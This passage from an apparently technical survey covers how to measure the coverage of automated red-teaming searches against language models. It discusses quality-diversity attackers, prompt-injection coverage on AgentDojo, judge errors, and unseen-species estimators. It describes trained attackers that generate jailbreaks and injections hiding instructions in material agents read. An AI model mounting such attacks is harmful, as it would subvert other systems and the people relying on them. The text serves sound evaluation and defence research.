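Here z<sub>1</sub> is the descriptor of the first solution, z<sub>2</sub> is the descriptor of the solution the evaluator found more similar to it, and z<sub>3</sub> is the descriptor of the other solution. *D* is the distance between two descriptors and *m* is a margin. The loss is zero when z<sub>3</sub> is farther from z<sub>1</sub> than z<sub>2</sub> is by at least *m*. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses people's answers to learn a descriptor for MAP-Elites. On a set of standard test problems, its descriptor matched people's requirements much better than one learned from data alone. Wang and colleagues mention such descriptors as an option for red teaming but have not tried them.

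The form of the archive matters as well. A distance-threshold archive, like the one in novelty search, has no fixed number of cells. AURORA uses a threshold *d*<sub>min</sub>, and one version of it adjusts the threshold at every iteration:

$$d_{\min} \leftarrow d_{\min} \times \big(1 + K(|C| - N)\big)$$

|*C*| is the number of stored solutions, *N* is the number the user wants, and *K* sets the strength of the correction. If the archive is too small, the threshold falls and more candidates qualify. If it is too large, the threshold rises. The archive therefore tends to level off near *N*, which was 10,000 in two of the experiments, and this says nothing about how many behaviours remain. Grillotti and Cully measured coverage separately, by sorting the stored solutions into a 40 × 40 grid of hand-made descriptors.

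### Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming

Wang and colleagues train their attackers to write a prompt for any cell on request. In each training step, the program picks a risk category *c* and an attack style *s*, and the attacker writes a prompt *x* that should fit both. The attacker's reward is

$$r(c, s, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x, y)\,\big]$$

where *y* is the target model's response. The first factor is the probability that the exchange belongs to the requested category, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The second is the probability that the prompt has the requested style, according to another language model. The third is how unsafe Llama Guard 3 judges the response to be. Because the factors multiply, a successful attack in the wrong style earns little, so repeating one trick in every cell doesn't pay as long as the style classifier recognises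 it.

The program also divides the attack styles among four attackers. Every 400 steps it checks which styles each attacker tends to produce and reassigns the styles accordingly. It stores earlier prompts by cell, so rare kinds of attack remain available for training.

The closest competitor was GFlowNets, which trains a single attacker to sample prompts in proportion to their reward. It covered 74% to 80% of the grid, compared with 96% to 98% for Wang and colleagues' method. The table gives the average QD-scores over five runs and a second set that Wang and colleagues calculated after a different language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabelled the attack styles.

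| Target model | GFlowNets | Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | GFlowNets, relabelled | Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2 | 102.2 | 71.7 | 96.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 | 93.9 | 73.7 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 101.3 | 130.2 | 91.8 | 117.4 |

The advantage over GFlowNets looks solid. The much larger advantage over Rainbow Teaming is harder to interpret, because Rainbow Teaming started from raw benchmark prompts that covered 11–13% of the grid, while the trained attackers learned from PAIR-improved versions of those prompts that covered 32–37%. Fine-tuning an attacker to write prompts for a requested cell raised coverage to 75–83% before any reward-based training, so a good part of the gain came from that step.

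When nearly every cell is full, coverage can hardly rise. Wang and colleagues varied the number of attackers and the interval between reassignments for Gemma-2-9B, and the QD-score ranged from 87.3 to 99.6 while coverage stayed between 96% and 99%. If some of these attackers found new kinds of failure, this grid couldn't show it.

### Circularity

Wang and colleagues use one taxonomy both to generate attacks and to measure their variety, and they reward their attackers for reaching the same cells that the evaluation later counts. This makes the evaluation circular, so a high score could mean that the attacks really differ, or only that the attacker is good at imitating the taxonomy's entries. The circularity also hides omissions, because the attacker is never instructed to try a technique outside the taxonomy, and the evaluation has no cell to show that the technique is missing.

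Relabelling with a second style classifier lowered all the QD-scores, by between 2% and 11% for the two methods in the table, but didn't change the ranking, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one classifier. However, the second classifier used the same list of eleven styles, and the risk categories and safety scores stayed the same. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of a different taxonomy to future work.

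Damianakis and Psounis (2026) check for circularity more thoroughly in *AUTOPI*. Their program, AutoPI, tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. It uses PIAtlas, the researchers' own taxonomy of ways to construct the hidden text, which has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection for every sub-technique and then reworks the ones that fail, usually until one succeeds. A technique counts as covered if at least one successful injection uses it.

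On AgentDojo, a set of 949 test scenarios, AutoPI covered 31 of the 34 techniques against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B. PIMiner, which draws on a library of attack strategies, covered 22. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI but covered 21 techniques, and more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority.

Damianakis and Psounis labelled the successful injections after the runs, so that the count would not depend on which techniques the attackers were targeting. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each text three times, without seeing which attacker wrote it or which technique it was targeting, and a label counted if at least two of the three attempts agreed. Of the successes from AutoPI's sweep through the taxonomy, 73% showed the requested sub-technique and 85% showed the right class. Counting by requested sub-technique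 would therefore have mislabelled about a quarter of these successes.

The labels still come from PIAtlas. An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared random samples of 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI's samples covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner's 20.4 and Climbing the Hill's 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner is much smaller here than in the full results, because PIMiner's remaining successes added fewer than two techniques, while AutoPI's added about eight. PIMiner's curve was almost flat at 22 techniques, even though all 34 worked for AutoPI or one of its three competitors.

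Very small samples reverse the order of PIMiner and AutoPI. On IPI Arena, a benchmark with 41 scenarios, samples of eight successes covered 16.9 techniques for PIMiner and 8.8 for AutoPI. PIMiner's injections combined 5.2 techniques on average and AutoPI's only 1.6, so PIMiner's count rose faster at the start. PIMiner also led on AgentDojo with samples of eight, and AutoPI overtook it only at about 60 successes. The results for Claude Haiku 5.5 need similar caution, because no attacker had more than six successes. Damianakis and Psounis report class coverage up to 400% higher than other attackers', which is five classes against one.

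Their last check uses no taxonomy. They replaced each injection's goal with placeholders, embedded the texts, and calculated the mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score, again using 98 successes from each method. With their main encoder, AutoPI and PIMiner were about level, with distances of 0.47 and 0.45 and Vendi scores of 9.7 each. With a second encoder, PIMiner led and AutoPI was roughly level with Climbing the Hill. AutoPI led with both encoders only on the scenarios that a standard, fixed injection had failed to break. On those scenarios, with the main encoder, AutoPI had a distance of 0.52 and a Vendi score of 14.9, compared with 0.44 and 10.1 for PIMiner.

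The second encoder is the more independent check, because the first comes from the work that introduced PIAtlas and was instructed to represent a text's rhetorical strategy, which is close to what PIAtlas classifies. So on the harder scenarios, there is good evidence that AutoPI's attacks are more varied by other standards too. Over all scenarios, though, its lead depends on counting variety the way PIAtlas does. Running AutoPI with a different taxonomy would be a stronger test, which Damianakis and Psounis have not yet done.

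### Testing whether the grid caused a flat curve

An evaluator can run three tests on an existing search without sending another prompt to the target model. The tests require a log of every attempt, including those rejected from the archive.

To check whether a flat curve is caused by the grid, the evaluator can recompute it at several resolutions. AutoPI's successes against Qwen3.6-35B cover all six classes, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques. Counting only classes would make the search look complete, even though 54 sub-techniques are still missing. If the curve is flat on a coarse grid but rising on a finer one, the coarse grid has run out of cells. If it is flat at every sensible resolution, cell size probably isn't the cause. To find out how fine a grid can usefully be, the evaluator can score some prompts twice. If the two scores often fall in different cells, the cells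 are too small, and repeats of a single prompt will look like new failures.

Another is to relabel the log with descriptors that the search never used. Ding and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm. Their searches used various descriptors, but they sorted all the results by the position of the arm's tip. (For this experiment, they simulated the human judgements from the true positions.) They sorted every solution a search had found and, separately, the solutions in its final archive. The table gives average coverage over 20 runs.

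| Descriptor used during the search | Every solution found | Final archive |
|---|---|---|
| Learned without feedback (a version of AURORA) | 63.2% | 18.9% |
| Learned from similarity judgements | 77.3% | 59.9% |
| True position of the tip | 79.5% | 79.5% |

The AURORA search had reached 63% of the grid, but its archive kept solutions from only 19%. Arms in quite different positions had evidently shared the same learned cells, and the search kept only the best one in each. Relabelling only the archive would have missed most of what the search found.

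For a language model, the new descriptors could be the type of harm in the response or the change a developer would have to make to prevent the failure. The evaluator should choose them before looking at the results, because almost any search will look unfinished under some descriptor, such as the exact number of words. If the relabelled curve still rises, the search was finding new kinds of failure that the original grid did not distinguish. If it is flat too, the plateau is more likely to have a cause other than the choice of descriptors.

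The remaining test is to look inside full cells. The evaluator takes recent failures from cells that filled long ago, including failures that the archive rejected because an older entry scored higher, and sorts them by how they work. If they work in different ways, the cell is merging kinds of failure and the count is too low. If all the failures in a random sample of 20 work the same way, the cell could still contain a second mechanism, but one responsible for a tenth of the cell's failures would be missing from such a sample only about 12% of the time. RainbowPlus makes this check easier because it keeps many prompts per cell. An archive that keeps only the best prompt lacks the evidence for this check, unless the program also saved a log.

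## Judging and labelling errors that distort the count

Even on a well-chosen grid, the count will be wrong if the judge mistakes refusals for failures or misses real failures, or if a classifier puts failures in the wrong cells. Some of these errors keep a discovery curve rising after the real failures have run out, and others flatten it too early.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a red-teaming run that reported many successful attacks. When they read the responses, they found that most were refusals, which the judge had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase from the prompt.

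Two rates describe a judge. Its sensitivity η is the chance that it flags a real failure, and its false-positive rate φ is the chance that it flags a response that isn't one. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that are real failures, also depends on the prevalence π, the share of all attempts that really succeed:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta + (1-\pi)\phi}$$

Noumi and colleagues consider a judge that looks for set phrases, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, when the prevalence of successes is 0.05. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed. The judge flags 45 of those and 285 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 330 flagged responses are successes, so the precision is about 0.14.

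A false-positive rate of 0.3 is a rough figure for a crude judge, and some judges do much better. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) tested eight automatic judges on the same 1,040 responses. People had labelled 48 of the responses (4.6%) as successful attacks, which is close to the prevalence in the example. The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Real successes found | Real successes missed | False positives | Precision |
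|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 41 | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 35 | 45 | 22% |

A plausible total is weak evidence that a judge works. OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 responses, not far from the true total of 48, but only 13 of the 58 were real successes.

The share of flagged responses that are real failures also falls as the target model gets safer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its judge with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training). The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that weren't failures and missed 23.6% of the real failures. At those rates, about 64% of its flags would be correct if one attempt in 20 succeeded, but only 25% if one in 100 did. Claims that a search has run out of new failures usually concern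 models that rarely fail, and the judge's flags are least reliable on those models.

### Why archives make this worse

A false-positive rate of 2.3% can add at most 2.3 percentage points to the success rate over all attempts. It can do far more damage to an archive, because a single error is enough to fill a cell. Suppose a search makes 24 attempts in each of 625 cells, about the average in the experiments of Munshi and colleagues, and the target model never fails. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that a cell contains at least one false failure is

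$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{24} \approx 0.43$$

The archive would show about 267 failing cells for a perfectly safe model. After 48 attempts per cell it would show about 420, and the extra cells would look like new failures found by searching longer.

Real judging errors aren't independent, and the search can multiply them. Once a false failure enters the archive, the search mutates it, and the copies may keep whatever caused the judge to mislabel the original. The search then gets better at producing judging errors instead of finding real failures in the target model.

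Keeping the highest score in each cell also favours prompts whose scores are too high by chance. If ten prompts are equally effective and the judge's scores vary a little, the archive keeps the one whose score was most inflated. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) compared search methods on four simulated robot tasks and found that MAP-Elites overestimated its archive more than any other method did. Even a version that generated every candidate at random overestimated less on three of the tasks. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing slight variations of the same solution until one gets a lucky result.

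A wrong entry can also block a real one. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, give the example of a robot that walks on four legs while a faulty sensor records three. The robot is placed in the cell for three-legged walkers, and since no real three-legged walker is as fast, none can replace it. The same could happen in red teaming if the judge gave a harmless response the top score. A real failure that scored 0.8 would then never enter the cell, and deleting the false entry later would leave the cell empty.

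### Testing entries again

Researchers who study quality-diversity search under noise call the archive a search returns "illusory". To measure what it really contains, they build a corrected archive by testing every entry many more times, taking the median of its scores and descriptors, and placing it in an empty grid according to those values. Some entries move to other cells, and some of those lose their new cell to a better entry. Earlier researchers used 50 tests per entry, and Flageat and Cully used 512.

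That is practical in a fast robot simulator, but querying a language model is more expensive. The archive for GPT-5-Mini had 452 entries, so testing each one 512 times would take about 231,000 queries, 15 times as many as the search itself. Testing each one ten times would take 4,520 queries, or 30% of the number used in the search.

A corrected archive shows the extent of the damage only after the search has finished. To prevent it, the program can test every candidate several times before storing it. However, with a budget of 1,024 evaluations per generation, testing each candidate 32 times allows only 32 new candidates. Repeated testing can also limit exploration. Flageat and Cully found that it sometimes produced smaller archives, probably because it rejected unreliable early solutions that could have led to better ones.

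Testing a candidate once and retesting it only if it enters the archive takes fewer evaluations. Flageat, Huber and colleagues use 25% of each generation's evaluations to retest stored entries, and keep up to eight candidates per cell so that another can replace the leader if it does badly. Their method matched or beat the best existing method on every task they tried. Flageat and Cully (2020) introduced the Deep-Grid algorithm, which needs no retesting, in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*. It keeps many entries per cell and lets a newcomer replace any of them, even one with a higher score. It works less well when errors in the descriptors are large compared with the cells, which is likely on a fine grid.

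All these methods assume that errors average out. Some do in red teaming, because the target model's responses and the judge's scores both vary. But if the judge always mistakes a quoted phrase for compliance, it will repeat that mistake in each of 512 tests. Repeated testing reduces random error, but someone still has to check the judge for consistent mistakes.

### Entries in the wrong cell

The program can also judge a response correctly and then file it in the wrong place. Suppose a search makes 15,000 evaluations, all of which really belong in one cell of a 625-cell grid, and the classifier sends 2% of them to random cells. Those 300 errors fill about

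$$625 \times \left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{625}\right)^{300}\right) \approx 238$$

cells, or 38% of the grid. For comparison, the MAP-Elites search against GPT-OSS-20B filled 227 cells of a grid that size. If the search continued to 30,000 evaluations, errors alone would fill about 386.

An error rate of 2% is not especially high. When Damianakis and Psounis checked AutoPI's successful attacks, about a quarter didn't show the sub-technique that the program had asked for. Real errors aren't spread at random, though. A model that scores prompts on a continuous scale will more often misplace them in a neighbouring cell, which may already be full, so the example probably overstates the effect on such grids. Errors also inflate the count of failing cells less than they inflate coverage. If 5% of the evaluations were failures, 15 failures would land in the wrong cells and add about 15 failing cells.

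### Effects on tests of saturation

Statistical tests of saturation depend heavily on singletons, the kinds of failure that a search has observed exactly once, because a search with many singletons probably has more to find. Random errors produce mostly singletons, since they rarely fall in the same cell twice. In the example above, about 186 of the 238 false cells contain one entry and 45 contain two. After 15,000 evaluations, the search would still fill a new cell about once every 81 attempts, even though it had already found every real kind of failure.

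Missed failures have the opposite effect. If a judge misses 23.6% of real failures at random, a kind of failure that occurs once has a 23.6% chance of going unrecorded, while a kind that occurs three times has only about a 1.3% chance. The errors are therefore more likely to remove rare kinds, which would have shown that the search was unfinished.

A judge can also miss more failures in one part of the grid than in another. The judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of the real failures in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. In an archive sorted by subject, the biology row could look emptier than the cybersecurity row even if the model failed equally often in both.

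Noumi and colleagues identify another source of missed failures. Sometimes the judge can't evaluate an attempt because the call returned an error, the provider blocked the response or the target model only partly complied. Red-teaming software often records these attempts as failed attacks, which Noumi and colleagues confirmed in PyRIT, a widely used tool. They argue that blocked and truncated responses disproportionately come from attacks that were working, though they don't measure how often this happens. If 30% of real successes were impossible to score, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 would have an effective sensitivity of 0.63. They recommend recording such attempts as a separate outcome, which would at least show how many attempts went unjudged.

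### Ecology's correction for false species

Ecologists who study microbes have the same problem with singletons. They identify species by sequencing DNA, and a sequencing error can make a known species look like a new one. The false species usually appears only once.

Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, estimate how many singletons there should have been from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times (*f*<sub>2</sub>, *f*<sub>3</sub> and *f*<sub>4</sub>):

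$$\hat f_1 = \frac{2f_2^2}{3f_3} + 2f_2\left(\frac{f_2}{3f_3} - \frac{f_3}{4f_4}\right)$$

One example is a sample of viral DNA from pig faeces. It contained 605 species seen twice, 129 seen three times and 41 seen four times, so each number was between three and five times the next. But it contained 8,025 singletons (species seen once), 13 times the number seen twice. The formula estimates 2,831 singletons, and using that number instead of the observed one reduced the estimated total, including unseen species, from 62,057 to 10,261.

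In Chiu and Chao's simulations without errors, the number of singletons eventually fell as the sample grew, because rare species turned up a second time. With a 10% error rate, the number kept rising, which they describe as a warning sign. An evaluator can easily check for it by plotting the same curve from the log of a red-teaming search.

The corrected total is much less certain than the warning sign. Two other methods estimated the number of species in the same pig sample at 1,990 and 846,113. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (Willis, 2016) describes a method that ignores the singleton count, but advises against using it because estimating the number of species without reliable singletons is "essentially impossible". In simulations with 5,000 species, a standard estimator was typically off by about 6 species when the singleton count was correct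 and by 264 when it was double the true count. Removing 80% of the singletons led to an error of 163, so deleting them all as a precaution does not solve the problem. According to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*, one common ecology program removes singletons and another keeps them.

The correction also requires reliable counts of species seen two, three and four times. Those counts are doubtful in red teaming, because the search copies its own false failures and can turn a false singleton into a species seen five times. But evaluators can check the singleton count directly by reading the response behind each singleton.

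### Duplicate crashes in fuzzing

In fuzzing, automatic labels can badly inflate a count even when every failure is real. A fuzzer may crash a program thousands of times through one bug, so researchers use software to remove the duplicates. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues checked how well this works on cxxfilt, a small programming tool. Two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, had produced 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule classed as unique. The rule counts a crash as new if it takes a branch that no earlier crash took, or skips one that every earlier crash took.

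Developers had since fixed most of the bugs, so Klees and colleagues built 812 successive versions of the program and ran every input on each one. If an input stopped causing a crash after a change, they attributed the crash to the bug that the change fixed. They also read these changes to check that each fixed a single bug, and split one that fixed several. Nine bugs caused the crashes for all but about 100 of the 57,142 inputs.

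The errors also affected the comparison between the fuzzers. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. It found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.066).

A second common method labels each crash by the last few function calls before it. This produced 595 labels for the nine bugs, which is much better but still 66 times too many. About 16% of the labels also had the opposite problem of covering crashes from more than one bug. Removing duplicates by label can therefore remove rare failures. One bug had caused only two crashes, and both shared their labels with other bugs, so it could have been deleted from the record.

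Klees and colleagues could use the developers' fixes to group crashes. Evaluators can rarely do this with language models, because retraining changes many behaviours at once, so they have to group failures by reading them.

### Auditing and replaying

The most direct remedy is to have people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including responses it classed as safe. A sample of only the flagged responses measures the judge's precision but not how many failures it missed. Finding missed failures takes more reading: if auditors read 300 randomly chosen "safe" responses and find no failures, the true failure rate among "safe" responses could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), or about 150 missed failures in 15,000 such responses.

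Using several judges can reduce the number of responses that need to be read. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 real successes, so reading only those 112, about 11% of the total, would have revealed 81% of the successes. It is still necessary to read a random sample of the rest, because all the judges may miss the same thing.

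A second judge can also screen out false alarms. Noumi and colleagues calculate that if the second judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, and checks only the responses that the first judge flagged, precision rises from 0.14 to 0.57. This works only if the judges make different mistakes, so two prompts to the same model add little. The second check also lowers overall sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.77, which is a reasonable loss if the goal is a cleaner list of failures but weakens a claim that none remain.

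People should check every singleton, since each false one raises the estimate of what is left to find. They can often check every failing cell too. The archive for GPT-OSS-20B had only 146 after 15,000 queries, few enough to read through. When an entry is false, they should search the log for other failures from the same cell before marking it empty, because the false entry may have kept a real one out of the archive.

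An overall accuracy figure can't replace these checks. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report 89% accuracy for their detector. If it were equally accurate on failures and safe responses, and 5% of responses were failures, only 30% of its alarms would be real. They treat its scores as signals for an audit and have experts confirm the failures.

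Wei and colleagues also report how often a failure recurs in repeated trials. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so reading the stored response shows whether the failure happened but not how often it happens. Measuring that requires replaying the prompt.

Evaluators shouldn't delete a confirmed failure because it doesn't recur when they replay the prompt. A prompt that triggers the failure 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never triggering it in ten replays. Deleting such cases would remove rare failures from the count and make the search look more complete than it is. It's better to keep the failure in the count and report its replay rate beside it.

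## Estimating the chance that the next attempt finds something new

Once the labels are reliable, an evaluator can use the counts behind a discovery curve to estimate both the chance that the next attempt shows a new kind of failure and the number of kinds not yet seen. The chance of finding a new kind can be tiny even when more than half of all kinds remain unseen.

### Testing as species discovery

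Ecologists face both questions whenever they survey a forest. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects, spiders and other arthropods from about half a hectare of rainforest, and found 6,144 species. Nobody can catch every animal, so ecologists have developed ways to estimate what a sample has missed.

Böhme (2018) applied these methods to software testing in *STADS* (short for "software testing as species discovery"). Each test input corresponds to one captured animal, and its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the path the input takes through the program. In red teaming, each attempt is an animal and each kind of failure is a species. Sample sizes in red teaming are closer to those in ecology than to those in fuzzing. A fuzzer can run a million inputs in a few minutes, whereas Munshi and colleagues made 15,000 queries per model.

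Böhme illustrates the problem with a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library. AFL displays the time since it last found a new path. The search was considerably slower after 24 hours than after 12, but the displayed time was 18 minutes at hour 12 and only 31 seconds at hour 24. This time depends so much on luck that it often changed by a factor of thousands within minutes.

The number of paths that AFL had taken exactly once was a much better guide. It fell from 447 to 95 between the two readings, even though the number of inputs rose from 63.6 million to 124.8 million. Böhme estimated from these figures that the average wait for a new path had grown from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes.

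### The Good-Turing estimate

A search that has found many singletons, which are kinds of failure seen only once, has probably missed other kinds that are just as rare or rarer, because each singleton was itself nearly missed. A kind that has appeared 500 times is almost no help in estimating what the search missed, since nearly any search of that length would have found it.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula while breaking German naval codes. If *n* is the number of attempts and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of singletons, the estimated chance that the next attempt shows a new kind is

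$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, we can remove one attempt from the log and check whether it shows a kind that appears nowhere in the rest. It does only if its kind is a singleton. Repeating this for each of the *n* attempts finds a new kind *f*<sub>1</sub> times.

The mathematics needs no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common they are. Suppose kind *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* on every attempt. The chance that it stays hidden for *n* attempts and then appears on the next one is *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that it appears exactly once in *n* + 1 attempts is *n* + 1 times as large, because its single appearance could come at any of *n* + 1 positions. Adding up over all kinds gives the identity that *Forking* (2026) uses to study which words a language model has not yet seen in a given context:

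$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1(n+1)]}{n+1} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

The right-hand side is the expected chance, after *n* attempts, that the next one finds something new. The usual formula counts singletons after *n* attempts instead of *n* + 1, which makes almost no difference in a long search.

The Fuzzing Book tests the estimate on its simulated codebreakers. In 2,000 messages, 802 keys appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new key was 802/2,000, or 0.401. In 1,000 further messages, the share that used a key not seen in the first 2,000 was 0.412.

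Suppose a red-teaming search has made 10,000 attempts and found 180 kinds of failure, including 40 that appeared once (singletons) and 20 that appeared twice (doubletons). The estimated discovery probability is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, which is about one new kind per 250 attempts. The standard error is roughly √(*f*<sub>1</sub> + 2*f*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*, where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of singletons, *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number of doubletons and *n* is the number of attempts. This gives 0.09 percentage points, so the true value is probably between 0.2% and 0.6%.

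The denominator includes attempts that the target model resisted. If 2,000 of the 10,000 attempts caused a failure, dividing by 2,000 would give 2%, the chance that the next *failure* is of a new kind. Both figures are useful, but an evaluator has to state which one they are reporting.

### How many kinds remain

The discovery probability doesn't reveal how many kinds are missing, because the same 0.4% could belong to a few rare kinds or to a great many extremely rare ones. The Chao estimator uses doubletons to help distinguish these cases. If *S* is the number of kinds found so far, the estimated total is

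$$\hat S_{\text{Chao}} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Suppose all the rare kinds are equally rare, and each appears λ times on average in a search of this length. The numbers of kinds that appear zero, one and two times will then be in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. The ratio of doubletons (*f*<sub>2</sub>) to singletons (*f*<sub>1</sub>) is therefore λ/2, so the number of kinds that never appeared is *f*<sub>1</sub>/λ, or *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>).

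Real kinds are not equally rare, and the rarest ones add a lot to the number unseen but very little to the number of singletons. Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator*, give a short proof that this can push the answer in only one direction. A standard inequality, Cauchy-Schwarz, shows that

$$\mathbb{E}[f_0]\,\mathbb{E}[f_2] \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]^2}{2}$$

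where *f*<sub>0</sub> is the number of unseen kinds. Dividing by E[*f*<sub>2</sub>] shows that the formula, applied to the expected counts, gives a lower bound on the expected number of unseen kinds.

The jackknife is an older approach. It asks how much the count would shrink if the search had been one attempt shorter, and extrapolates from that. Removing an attempt loses a kind only if the attempt contained a singleton, so the first-order version depends only on singletons. The second-order version also considers the loss of two attempts, which brings in doubletons. For a long search, they are approximately

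$$\hat S_{\text{J1}} = S + f_1 \qquad\qquad \hat S_{\text{J2}} = S + 2f_1 - f_2$$

The table applies all of these formulas to the example search, and to one that differs only in having 4 doubletons instead of 20.

| Estimate | 20 doubletons | 4 doubletons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next attempt shows a new kind | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Total kinds, Chao | 220 | 380 |
| Total kinds, first jackknife | 220 | 220 |
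| Total kinds, second jackknife | 240 | 256 |

The chance of finding something new is the same in both searches, but Chao's estimate of the number of unseen kinds is 40 in one and 200 in the other. If 40 unseen kinds share a probability of 0.4% equally, each has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing per attempt. If 200 kinds share it, each has a one in 50,000 chance. The chance of finding something new can therefore be small even when many kinds remain unseen, and an evaluator who reports only that chance could badly mislead readers about how many remain.

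Continuing the search would help to tell the two cases apart. Böhme gives a formula from ecology for the number of kinds that a search should have found after *m* more attempts. It works as if every unseen kind had the same chance *q* of appearing on each attempt:

$$q = \frac{f_1}{n\hat f_0 + f_1} \qquad\qquad \hat S(n+m) = S + \hat f_0 - \hat f_0(1-q)^m$$

The hat on *f*<sub>0</sub> marks an estimate, which here is Chao's 40 for the first search and 200 for the second.

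With another 10,000 attempts, the first search should find about 25 more kinds of failure and the second about 36. The discovery probability should fall to about 0.15% in the first search but only to 0.33% in the second. Ecologists usually avoid extrapolating beyond twice the original sample size.

Estimates of the total are much less stable than estimates of the discovery probability. If the second search had produced two doubletons instead of four, Chao's estimate would have been 580. With no doubletons, the formula divides by zero, and a common substitute, *S* + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub> − 1)/2, gives 960. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid the problem by adding 1 to the number of doubletons, which would lower the estimate from 380 to 340.

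The lower bound also holds only on average, so the estimate from a single search can exceed the true total. In Böhme's run on the image library, the counts after 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370 paths. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the same formula gave a total of 5,408.

No formula can give an upper bound on the number of kinds without further assumptions because, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, any number of kinds could exist with probabilities so small that no realistic sample would contain them. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, discusses a version of this objection that imagines a program written with a branch almost no input takes. He replies that the estimators don't need to assume anything about how rare a behaviour can be, and that typical programs aren't like this.

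That reply works better for the discovery probability than for the total. A branch that one input in a trillion reaches adds almost nothing to the chance that the next input shows something new, but it still adds one to the total. Its probability may also understate its importance for security, because a human attacker who suspects it exists can aim for it.

### From new behaviour to new failures

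So far, the kinds have been kinds of failure. Software testers usually count something else, such as branches or blocks of code, because a well-tested program may not crash at all during a test. They then need to relate new code to new bugs. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out the relationship as a chain of inequalities:

$$\text{residual risk} \;\le\; \text{discovery probability} \;\le\; \text{coverage rate}$$

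Residual risk is the chance that the next attempt triggers a failure not yet found. The discovery probability is the chance that the next attempt shows anything new, harmful or not. The coverage rate is the *average number* of new things per attempt, which can exceed 1.

Suppose one attempt in 100 shows something new, each of those attempts shows five new things, and one in ten of those attempts is a failure. The discovery probability is then 1%, the coverage rate 5% and the residual risk 0.1%.

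The first inequality is loose when most new behaviour is harmless. The search against GPT-5-Mini is an extreme case, since it filled 452 cells without finding anything that met the judge's standard for a failure. A discovery probability calculated from new cells would have greatly overstated the chance of finding a failure.

The inequality can also fail if a new failure isn't counted as a discovery. Böhme avoids this by treating a crashing input and a harmless input that take the same path as different species. If an evaluator records only which cells are full, a new kind of failure that falls into an occupied cell counts toward the residual risk but not toward the discovery probability for cells.

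The second inequality is loose when an attempt finds several new kinds at once. If each attempt can show only one kind, the discovery probability and the coverage rate are equal. But a single program input may run thousands of blocks of code, many of which can only run together.

### Counting attempts instead of singletons

When one attempt can show several kinds, *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* estimates the coverage rate, not the discovery probability. Lee and Böhme illustrate the difference with an imaginary program that has two main parts. Almost every input goes to the first part and runs 20 to 30 blocks of code. The 100th input is the first to reach the second part, where it runs about 1,000 new blocks.

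| Inputs so far | Singletons | Inputs containing a singleton | Singletons per input | Share of inputs containing a singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 23 | 100% |
| 99 | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 2% |
| 100 | 1,021 | 3 | 10.21 | 3% |
| 190 | 1,533 | 3 | 8.07 | 2% |

One input raises the singleton-based estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too high to be a probability. After the 190th input reaches the second part again by a partly different route, the estimate is still above 8.

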